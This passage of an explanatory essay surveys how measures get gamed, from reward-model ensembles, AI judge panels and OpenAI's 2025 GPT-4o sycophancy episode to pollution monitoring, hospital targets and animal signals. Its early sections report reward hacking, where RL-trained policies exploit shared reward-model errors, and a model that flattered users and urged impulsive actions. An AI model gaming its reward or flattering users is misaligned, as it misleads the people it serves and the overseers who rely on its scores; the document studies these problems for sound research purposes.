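Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and looked for gaming in the outputs themselves. They also varied pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text before it is fine-tuned on human judgements. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could build ensembles whose members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

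The 25 reward models for each task and size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but this hid differences in which answers they rated highest. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for a helpful assistant's replies. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the model used to pick the best answer overrated the answers it picked.

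Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, the summary chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining beat the starting policy's in 90 percent of cases. The rate was 87.3 percent for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 percent for the average single model. In reinforcement learning, true quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles that differed in pretraining. The judge in these comparisons was a still larger reward model, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that it shared some errors with the ensembles because it was trained on the same preference data. When they used a different language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more over-optimization.

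The rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. Taking the mean was usually the best choice or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse than the alternatives overall. Scores from different models also aren't directly comparable, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. One model might add three points to every answer to a prompt without changing any comparison, and the lowest of five scores would then partly depend on which model used the lowest scale. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

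They then identified five kinds of gaming that even the more diverse ensembles did not stop:

- The assistant wrote lists in about half of its replies, although only about 8 percent of the replies in the preference data had that format.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles, which the researchers trained for factual accuracy, became much shorter.
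- The same news summaries left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Every model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining the models made no difference. In the preference data, people had liked slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training took both to an extreme. Over-optimization produces answers unlike anything in the models' training data. The researchers' explanation is that the models disagree usefully about close calls but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on answers like these.

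Both studies found that ensembles reduce gaming, but they differ on what gaming remains. Coste and colleagues mostly tested whether an ensemble removes errors that only one member makes, and it does. Eisenstein and colleagues used data from real raters, whose habits every member had learned, and an ensemble can't remove errors that all its members share.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five full reward models take about five times the memory and computation of one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less. One uses a single shared network with several small output layers that each give a score. Another, a LoRA ensemble, uses the same base model for every member and adds a small set of trainable parameters for each. The comparison that *UMM-RM* cites found LoRA ensembles more effective against gaming than separate output layers alone. A third design averages the parameters of several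 trained reward models into one model.

The third design, weight averaging, takes no more computation to run than a single model. According to *PIRA* (2025), it makes scores more stable on unfamiliar data. But the averaged model gives only one score, so the developer can no longer penalize disagreement among models.

All of these designs save resources by sharing more between members, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the problem in such sharing. They point out that the work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging had used only models that differed in fine-tuning. *PIRA* also lists newer reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, and describes them as often complex and hard to apply. Most of them share the weakness of an ensemble, because an uncertainty estimate based on the training data may be too low for answers far outside that data.

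### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that analyzing the members' scores cannot reveal an error they all share. In the table above, all five models give one answer a 9. The answer might deserve a 9, or it might deserve a 2 and they all overrate it by 7. Either way, the scores are the same and their disagreement is zero. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how its errors arise.

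They also calculate how much a wider search can exploit what remains. If the developer picks the best of K answers by the ensemble's average, and the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the error in the average, leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The formula shows how much extra searching an ensemble can withstand. Suppose that one reward model has an error variance of 1 and the developer picks from 32 answers. Five reward models with independent errors have a v of 0.2, and the limit doesn't reach the same level until the search covers about 33 million answers. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6 and the same limit arrives at about 320 answers. An ensemble with correlated errors therefore resists about ten times as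 much searching as a single model, which is useful but easy for a developer with more computing power to use up.

Afrin and Shihab ran a small test on real models, in which five AI judges chose among 32 answers that a weak language model had written to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the five judges' scores yielded a correct answer for 12 of the 44 problems that had at least one. The best single judge, selected on separate data, found 9, and the lowest-score rule found 13. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Compared with the average single judge, the ensemble chose slightly better answers and overstated their quality much less. The researchers could detect these errors because a program can check mathematics answers. On open-ended prompts, they tried two outside judges as a standard of quality, but the two tended to rank answers in opposite directions.

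### Panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly ask general-purpose language models to grade answers, and a panel of models from different companies looks more independent than five copies of one reward model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how two statements relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and the majority's answer counted as correct.

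Kohli uses the correlation between the judges' errors to calculate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information, with another form of the previous section's formula. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, but nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

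The panel also barely improved on its best member on the main dataset, scoring 72.0 percent against 71.8. On the other two datasets, it scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below the best judge. A panel can still be useful, because the best judge on the main dataset was not the best on the second, and a developer without the correct answers may not know which to trust. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, reports a panel that beat all its members even though its 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel, but most of the correlation remained even between families.

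*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat more encouraging result, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In all three studies, the judges graded fixed sets of items. A policy being trained would keep moving towards whatever the panel overrates, so the judges' errors might matter more in training than these figures suggest.

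Similarity between the judge and the policy is another problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how much more two models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance. The correction for chance is needed because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure also distinguishes models that choose the same wrong option from models that choose different wrong options, and it accounts for each model's confidence.

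They then had nine AI judges mark answers from a range of other models, without access to the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71 percent of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67 percent, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on a multiple-choice version with known answers and the Llama model 51 percent. The effect wasn't limited to models from the same family, so choosing a judge from another company is not enough to avoid it.

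Goel and colleagues also found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, the judges on a panel will become less independent even if each one gets better. The panel may still be better overall because its judges make fewer errors, but the errors that remain would be the ones a panel is least able to catch.

### When an added signal weakens a check

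Reward models that all predict the same human judgement are backup signals, in the biologists' terms. A rubric that scores an answer separately for accuracy, safety and tone is closer to multiple messages. But if one AI judge scores every criterion, its bias toward long answers could raise all the scores at once. And if the developer adds the scores together, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low one on another, as in the nail factory.

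OpenAI had a problem of this kind with ChatGPT in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An update to the GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

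The new signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A weighted average shows how this can happen without any change to the original signal. Suppose that the primary signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, and user ratings put the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's lead is

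2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w

At a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by 1 point. At any weight above 0.4, the flattering answer wins, even though the primary signal is as accurate as before.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report any weights or any experiment that removes only the user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but the company thinks several may have contributed to the sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

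Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one had some of the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns like the testers' block a release even when the numbers look good.

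## Does changing or hiding the measure prevent gaming?

Gaming a measure takes preparation. A school that drills its pupils for a test has to know what the test will cover, and birds need many generations of consistent mate preference to evolve longer tails. A regulator can try to make that preparation useless. It can rotate the criterion, so that what counted last year doesn't count this year. It can keep the criterion secret, as credit agencies do with their scoring formulas and some makers of AI tests with their questions. Or it can announce everything that might be tested and choose what to test at random, as in an exam on a published syllabus.

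Rotating the measure shortens the time a trick is useful, and keeping it secret leaves agents unsure which trick would work. If the measure is drawn at random from a known set, agents know everything that might count, but neglecting any of it is risky.

### Preferences that change from year to year

Lark buntings are songbirds of the North American plains. The biologists Alexis Chaine and Bruce Lyon recorded which males found mates on a Colorado grassland. Females favoured males with large white wing patches in 2000 and males with small ones in 2002, according to Science News' *Bird fads weaken sexual selection*. In *Variable selection in a variable world*, Chaine (2008) describes following four plumage signals over five breeding seasons.

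Such changes hold back exaggeration because a reversed preference cancels earlier gains. Suppose a generation lasts one year, and males with a gene for larger patches have 10 percent more offspring than other males when females like large patches, and 10 percent fewer when females like small ones. After one year of each, the ratio of carriers to other males has changed by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so the gene has gained nothing. If females had merely stopped caring about patches in the second year, the factor would still be 1.1, and the next gain would only have been delayed. UC Santa Cruz, where Lyon works, likewise describes the females' flexibility as dampening the trend towards more elaborate ornaments, and suggests that it may keep male plumage varied.

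BioEd Online's *fickle females keep changing their minds* reports that the females appear to choose traits that indicate which males will be best in current conditions, although the link between particular traits and abilities such as defending a nest needs more research. If that is right, they change their criterion because the quality that matters changes, not in response to gaming, and the protection against exaggeration is a by-product.

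The case also seems to conflict with McCoy and Haig's argument, taken from Fisher, that a female who drops a popular criterion has sons that other females reject. One possible explanation is that female lark buntings change their preferences together, so no female drops a criterion alone. Their sons will also face the preferences of a later year, which may be different again.

Mate preference in collared flycatchers changes within a breeding season. Qvarnström, Pärt and Sheldon, in *Adaptive plasticity in mate preference linked to differences in reproductive effort*, showed experimentally that only females that breed late prefer males with a large forehead patch. If early breeders are indifferent and a third of females breed late, a larger patch brings a third of the benefit it would if every female preferred it. This weakens selection for larger patches but doesn't reverse it, and males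 can evolve to suit the pattern because it follows the time of breeding.

Selection favours traits that did well in past seasons, so male lark buntings cannot evolve in advance to suit an unusual preference next year. For them, the criterion changes unpredictably, even though neither species hides its preferences.

### Ten topics and one question

A human regulator's simplest choice is whether to announce what a test will cover. Some educators worry that high-stakes tests make teachers and pupils ignore whatever isn't tested. Others reply that learning the tested material is better than learning nothing. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) argues that the right rule depends on how difficult learning and monitoring are, and that people who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives.

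Suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers one of them, and a pupil who knows that topic gets a reward worth 100 units of effort. If the school draws the topic at random and keeps it secret, each topic a pupil learns has a 1 in 10 chance of earning the reward, so its expected return is 10 units. A pupil who needs 8 units of effort to learn each topic will learn all ten, while one who needs 12 will learn none. If the school announces the topic instead, both pupils will learn only that one. Secrecy therefore leads the first pupil to learn nine more topics and the second to learn one fewer.

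The same reasoning applies to speeding, the comparison in Lazear's title. If a few patrol cars could be anywhere on a long road, the risk at any one point may be too small to slow a driver in a hurry. Announcing where the cars are at least slows the driver there. A larger reward or fine can also make up for a low chance of being tested or caught. With a reward of 150, the expected return on each topic is 15, and both pupils learn everything.

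The school can also choose something in between. If it announces a shortlist of eight topics and draws the test from those, each topic on the list returns 12.5, which is enough for both pupils. The number of topics learned is then:

| Effort per topic | Topic announced | Drawn from a shortlist of 8 | Drawn from all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a class split evenly between the first two kinds of pupil, pupils study an average of eight topics with the shortlist, compared with five with the full draw and one with the announcement. But the school has to know roughly how hard its pupils find the work, and it gives up on the two topics left off the list. Pupils who find the work much harder, like those in the last row, would need a list of no more than three topics.

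In this example, the only way to do well is to learn the material. A random draw stops pupils from skipping topics, but it doesn't prevent a trick that works on every topic, such as getting the exam paper beforehand.

### Pay that depends on a coin toss

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of hiding what an exam will cover to Jeremy Bentham. He argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a field equally if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer and colleagues extend the idea to pay and work out when the benefits of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks.

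In the model, an employer wants a worker to balance effort between two tasks, but the worker finds one task easier and only the worker knows which. Effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, and pay rises linearly with measured performance on each. If the employer announces the rates of pay, it cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a menu of contracts. It can do better by committing to toss a coin between two pay schemes, each of which rewards a different task more heavily. The worker then has to divide their effort before knowing which scheme will apply.

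Suppose a hospital manager has ten units of effort to divide between shorter waits and cleaner wards. If both earn 2 per unit, the manager will put everything into whichever is easier. If a later coin toss decides which task earns 3 per unit and which earns 1, putting all the effort into one task earns either 30 or 10, while splitting it evenly always earns 20. The average is 20 either way. A manager who would give up 4 to avoid the gamble will prefer the even split unless concentrating on the easier task saves effort worth more than 4. A manager who doesn't mind risk will concentrate on the easier task as before.

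The coin toss therefore works by imposing a risk, and the employer has to pay workers more to accept it. For any random scheme, some announced scheme produces the same total effort with less risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an announced scheme is better if the worker doesn't privately know which task is easier, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to put effort into both tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks.

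They also find that the best random scheme beats every announced one when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a small risk is then enough to restore the balance. The same is true when the worker strongly dislikes risk and luck has little effect on measured performance. In the limit, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task the worker found easier.

Ederer and colleagues mention U.S. law schools, which U.S. News ranked using published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise their median entrance score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Random weights would make it riskier for a school to neglect any one indicator. But a school could respond by gaming all the indicators equally, because random weights reward balanced effort whether it goes into teaching or gaming.

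### An air monitor that runs one day in six

A regulator can also publish the measure and the standard but hide when it will check. For particle pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead publishes many sites' monitoring dates before the year begins. To enforce national limits, it relies mostly on monitors that collect particles on filters, which staff gather and analyse by hand. By the agency's figures from 1993, daily monitoring costs about $41,000 per site each year, and monitoring one day in six costs about $21,000. Many sites therefore monitor one day in six. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random schedule would have been more expensive to administer.

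Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. The satellite estimates particle concentration from how particles scatter and absorb sunlight. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, levels were 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, roughly the difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were flat across the unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day.

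The gap is hard to explain by anything except the monitoring calendar. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, and none around more than 800 monitors that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no legal limit. After a monitor shut down, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days it used to monitor. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on those days and had not simply moved their pollution to the days in between.

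They seem to have done so mainly when pollution was high enough to risk breaching the annual fine-particle standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. The gap was more than 7 percent when the previous month's level had exceeded that standard, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If particles at ground level follow the same pattern, a 7 percent gap makes the recorded average about 5.5 percent too low. A county could then record an average of 14.5 micrograms while its residents breathed 15.3.

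Local governments may have contributed to the pollution gap. When a county breaks the limits, both the county and its factories face costly restrictions, so officials have a reason to keep the air clean on monitored days. They can issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. In Zou's data, such warnings were 10 percent more likely to begin on monitored days, which amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings. This is direct evidence of strategic timing, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the warnings caused.

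If the EPA chose the same number of monitoring days at random, a polluter would have to cut emissions every day to be sure of cutting them on the monitored days. Honest polluters would not be worse off, because they can comply with a limit without knowing when it will be checked. But the local agencies that monitor the air also have a stake in the results, and anyone who sets up a filter knows when it will run. A random schedule would therefore work only if the people who prepare the monitors did not pass on the dates or act on them.

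More frequent monitoring is another option. At sites that ran one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 percent and Zou could not distinguish it from zero, although sites far from any daily monitor showed a detectable response. But a later report by the EPA's inspector general, described in Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), found about 9 percent more fine particles when some one-day-in-three monitors were offline, and about 4 percent more when some daily monitors were. Monitors can go offline for reasons that also affect the air, so these larger figures are weaker evidence of gaming than Zou's comparison, which uses dates fixed in advance.

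### Published targets in English hospitals

In 2001 the English health service began giving each of its organisations a star rating based on about 50 published measures, a few of which were key targets. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what followed.

The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

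Patients' accounts suggest that some of the improvement was real, but that it was smaller than in the official figures. In a survey for 2002/03, 69 percent of emergency patients reported spending less than four hours in the department. Two years later, 77 percent reported this, while the official figure was 96 percent.

Bevan and Hood collected many examples of gaming. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and an inspection found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In some records the number of responses spiked at eight minutes, as if staff had reclassified slightly slower ones. Hospitals kept patients in ambulances until they could see them within four hours of entry, and McCoy and Haig mention ambulance companies that bought makeshift tents to hold such patients. One hospital met a target for new eye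 appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Unpredictable measurement would have stopped some of these tricks but not others. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials measured waiting times. As with the air monitors, these steps would have been much less useful if the hospitals had not known the dates. If officials had chosen measures at random from a wider set that included follow-up appointments, neglecting follow-up patients would have been risky. But a falsified response time looks equally good on any date, so detecting it requires an independent check of the records.

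Bevan and Hood recommend making assessment "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". Hospitals would know how assessors choose their measures, but could see only afterwards which ones they had chosen. Bevan and Hood compare this to speed cameras. Drivers can look up where the cameras are, but cannot tell which are on or what speed triggers them. Their evidence about gaming comes from a system that did not work this way, so it does not test this proposal.

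Bevan and Hood also discuss a case in which the exact threshold is worth hiding. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later analysis of the records concluded that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if he had known how many deaths would trigger an inquiry, he would probably have stayed below that number. Hiding the threshold would have done little harm to honest doctors, who don't need to know it to treat patients properly.

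### When a secret rule rejects good applicants

Honest people are worse off when they cannot see the criterion they have to meet. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that secrecy can also harm the regulator. They define the price of opacity as the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. If the price is positive, the regulator would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

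Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50, but applicants can add up to 10 points with tricks such as holding several credit cards. The bank knows this, so it sets the threshold at 60. If the threshold is public, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 raises their measured score to 60 and gets a loan, while nobody below 50 can reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, but even honest applicants in that range have to use the tricks.

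Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants guess 58, which is only two points too low. Those with scores from 50 to 58 raise them to 58, and the bank rejects them. Those with 58 or 59 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and are also rejected. The bank loses every good customer between 50 and 60. If applicants guess 63 instead, those below 53 think the threshold is out of reach and don't try. The others succeed, but some put in more effort than they needed to.

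Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, secrecy changes the outcome only for people whom the bank would accept under a public rule but rejects under a secret one. Secrecy therefore helps the bank only if most of these people are bad risks. They would be if the bank had set its threshold without allowing for gaming. With a public threshold of 50, applicants with true scores from 40 to 50 could all get loans by gaming. If the bank kept the threshold secret and they guessed 48, it would reject them all. So secrecy can have some of the same effect as a higher threshold, but a bank that uses both may reject many of the people it wants.

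They also show that secrecy must do harm if it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the public rule's error rate. The public rule would have mistakenly accepted any bad applicant whom secrecy shuts out, so these applicants cannot outnumber the rule's mistakes. If the affected group is more than twice the number of mistakes, most of it must be good applicants.

Ghalme and colleagues estimated how large the effect could be by running simulations with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending website. The simulated applicants tried to infer a secret rule from a sample of earlier decisions and changed their details accordingly. When they saw only a few decisions, the rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate than if it had been public. When they saw 4,096 decisions each, it was still about 4 points less accurate, partly because many applicants changed their details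 in the right direction but stopped just short of the threshold. Because the applicants and their responses were simulated, these figures show what can happen with realistic data, not how much accuracy actual lenders lose by keeping their rules secret.

In the simulations, secrecy also hurt good applicants. When applicants saw few decisions, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants whom the public rule would have accepted. Ghalme and colleagues then used the website's real social network and assumed that applicants could see the outcomes of people up to two links away. One user would have received a loan with her original details, but nearly all her contacts had failed, which misled her into changing them, and the rule then rejected her. Better-connected users made better guesses about the rule, so a secret rule can favor them even if nobody leaks it.

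Leaks widen that advantage, since anyone with access to the rule can use it or pass it on while honest outsiders keep guessing. Outsiders may also work out the rule themselves. In Germany, a campaign asked people to donate their credit records so that it could reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. While the formula is secret, people rejected under it have no good way to contest the decision, because they cannot show that the company misapplied it. Publishing the rule afterwards, as Bevan and Hood suggest, makes appeals possible but also gives agents more information about the next round.

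### When agents know the whole pool

A regulator that rotates its measures and publishes each one after use eventually reveals the whole pool to agents. Whether rotation still deters gaming after that depends on how long tricks keep working and how many measures there are. Suppose the regulator picks one measure at random each year, scoring well is worth 100, and a trick for one measure costs 60 to develop. If the trick works for only one year and the pool has five measures, its expected return is 20, so developing it in advance is not worthwhile. If it works for ten years, its expected return is 200, so developing it is worthwhile. With a pool of 20 measures, the same ten-year trick has an expected return of 50, which is less than it costs to develop.

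Publishing the order in advance removes this protection. An agent can then develop each trick just before the year it will be useful, for a return of 100, so even a trick that lasts one year is worth developing. The EPA's calendar had the same weakness.

A larger pool can discourage honest preparation too. In the earlier exam, a pupil who needs 8 units of effort to learn each topic learns all ten, but would learn none if there were twenty. Rotation works best when real quality helps on every measure and each trick helps on only one. Suppose improving quality costs 300 and raises every measure for ten years, returning 1,000 in total whatever the size of the pool. If a trick that lasts ten years costs 60, a full set costs 300 for a pool of five measures, the same as real improvement, and 480 for a pool of eight. With any pool larger than five, improving is the better choice even for an agent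 that knows every measure in it.

At that point the agent has much the same incentives as if the regulator judged by all the measures at once, but the regulator has to run only one each year. Like judging by several cues, rotation fails if one easy trick raises every measure.

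## Can a regulator win by adapting faster than the agents?

A regulator can watch for new tricks and change its measure when one appears, instead of rotating measures regardless of what the agents do. McCoy and Haig suggest that honest assessment remains possible as long as the examiner stays one step ahead of the examinee.

Like rotation, faster adaptation by the regulator gives agents less time to benefit from a trick, so developing it is less likely to be worth the effort. Suppose a trick takes 60 units of effort to develop and brings in 10 a month until the regulator blocks it. If the regulator takes a year, the trick brings in 120 and is worth developing, but if the regulator takes four months, it brings in only 40 and isn't. Agents can speed up too. If they learn to exploit a new trick twice as intensively, it brings in 20 a month, and the regulator has to block it within three months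 to keep it from being worth developing.

### Three rates in the evolution of signals

A commentary published with John and colleagues' article uses relative speed to explain a disagreement among biologists. Many evolutionary models predict that costly signals stay reliable, whereas the proxy treadmill implies that they wear out. The commentary compares three rates of change:

- Δp is the rate at which receivers change their preference for the signal.
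- Δs is the rate at which signallers increase their investment in it, for example by growing longer tails.
- Δm is the rate at which the signal's marginal cost falls. The marginal cost is what each extra unit takes out of the signaller, such as the chance of survival lost to another centimetre of tail.

The ratio Δp/Δs shows how quickly receivers adapt relative to the signal's growth, and Δm/Δs shows whether cost still limits that growth. Together, the two ratios define a map with three main regions.

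In region A, receivers adapt much faster than signals grow, and the marginal cost hardly changes. The best-known models of this region use the handicap principle, which says that a costly signal is reliable because fitter animals can bear more of it. Suppose each unit of signal brings a male a benefit of 1, and a signal of size s has a cost of ms²/2q, where q is his quality. His best signal size is q/m. If m is 1, males of quality 1 and 2 produce signals of 1 and 2, and a female can tell them apart. Even in this region, errors in females' perception can start a treadmill.

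In region B, the marginal cost falls faster than investment grows. If m in the example falls by 1 percent per generation, the best signal grows by about 1 percent per generation, so cost determines how fast the signal grows. If m falls by 10 percent, the best signal grows by 11 percent. But if tails can lengthen by only 5 percent per generation, that limit determines the growth rate, and cost no longer matters. A signal that began as a costly one therefore inflates anyway, and only signals that grow slowly stay stable. The pregnancy hormone CG, which lasts longer in the blood, may be a case of this kind.

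As in the score model, uniform inflation doesn't change the ranking. But if m halves only for the poorer male, both males produce a signal of 2 and the female can't tell them apart.

In region C, receivers change slowly compared with the signal, so inflated signals persist for longer and are replaced less often. Suppose each new signal works for 20 generations, until some males find a way to fake it. If females need 5 generations to adopt a replacement, there are 40 replacements in 1,000 generations and the signal is unreliable 20 percent of the time. If females need 80 generations, there are 10 replacements and the signal is unreliable 80 percent of the time. An observer who judged gaming by the number of replacements would wrongly conclude that the second population had less of it.

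The same rates distinguish between two explanations of index signals, which biologists regard as impossible to fake. Such a signal might have a high marginal cost that never falls, or something other than cost might fix its level. To support the second explanation, a researcher would have to show that whatever limits the signal's growth is unrelated to the cost of producing it. The height of a dwarf mongoose's scent mark, for example, might have looked like an index of body size before mongooses began doing handstands to place their marks higher.

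The scheme organizes existing models and proves nothing new. It builds on an earlier model of signal inflation that holds the marginal cost fixed. The commentary calls for a full model in which that cost can fall. Such a model could show more precisely when a treadmill will start. The commentary also gives no measured rates for any species.

### How female sea lampreys escaped a trap

Sea lampreys are jawless fish that swim up rivers to spawn once and then die. Their larvae live in streams near the spawning grounds and release a bile compound called 3kPZS, which migrating adults follow upstream. Mature males release the same compound from their gills, and it attracts females that are ready to spawn. Other lamprey species use it only as a larval scent, which suggests that male sea lampreys exploited an attraction that already existed, which biologists call a sensory trap.

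McCoy and Haig present the case as an arms race. Once females began to judge males by the scent, selection favoured males that could make a lot of it. They quote research reporting that males increase production in their livers "up to 8000-fold", though this may not measure how much the signal has inflated over evolutionary time. Small males may also game the signal, since they have disproportionately large livers and produce more of the compound, which could make them seem bigger than they are.

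Females adapted by responding to another chemical. Larvae release more of a related compound, PZS, than of 3kPZS, while males release much less PZS. Spawning females avoid mixtures rich in PZS, so they swim towards males rather than larvae. According to *Behavioral, Endocrine, and Neuronal Responses to Odors in Lampreys*, PZS weakens the response to 3kPZS in the female's olfactory tissue, though nobody yet knows how.

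Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, tested whether females make the same distinction earlier, while still migrating. At night, they pumped scents into the two channels around an island in a Michigan river and tracked tagged females released about 250 metres downstream. Of 888 females, 293 entered one of the channels. Synthetic mixtures attracted them whether the proportions were typical of larvae or of males. When each channel carried one of these mixtures, the females showed no preference, but only 31 made a choice, so the test could have missed a weak preference. When the channels carried the natural odours instead, the females preferred that of larvae, probably because it contains other attractive compounds.

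The difference makes sense if selection changes females only where mistakes matter. A spawning female has between a few days and a week to find a mate, and following larvae could waste much of that time. A migrating female loses little by following males, since they too are in streams suitable for spawning. Fissette and colleagues think the male scent probably helps females by shortening their search. Males may have started by exploiting females' attraction to larvae, but both sexes now seem to benefit from the signal, which complicates the arms-race reading.

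They compare lampreys with splitfins, fish whose males have a yellow tail band that resembles a damselfly larva. Females mistook the band for food, which made them worse at foraging. They first evolved a higher threshold for responding, but males then evolved more conspicuous bands. The deception ended when females stopped treating the band as food at all. They now seem to use it to judge males, because a bright band takes a lot of resources to grow. In both species, the kind of response seems to have mattered at least as much as its speed, although neither case includes measurements of how quickly each sex evolved.

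### When repeated retraining settles down

Human regulators can revise their measures far more often than natural selection can. A bank might refit its credit model every quarter, and an AI developer might retrain a reward model several times. In each case, the latest data partly reflect how agents responded to the previous version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when this repeated refitting converges.

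In their model, a regulator deploys a predictive model, agents respond to it, and the regulator retrains on the resulting data. The population's sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The regulator trains by minimizing a loss function, which penalizes wrong predictions. The function's minimum curvature, γ, determines how precisely the data identify the best parameters, and β is the most its slope can change when a data point moves by one unit.

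Suppose two successive versions of the model differ by a distance d. The data can then shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best parameters move by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If ε is less than γ/β, then εβ/γ is below 1 and the model converges to a stable point. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the model's distance from that point at least halves every round.

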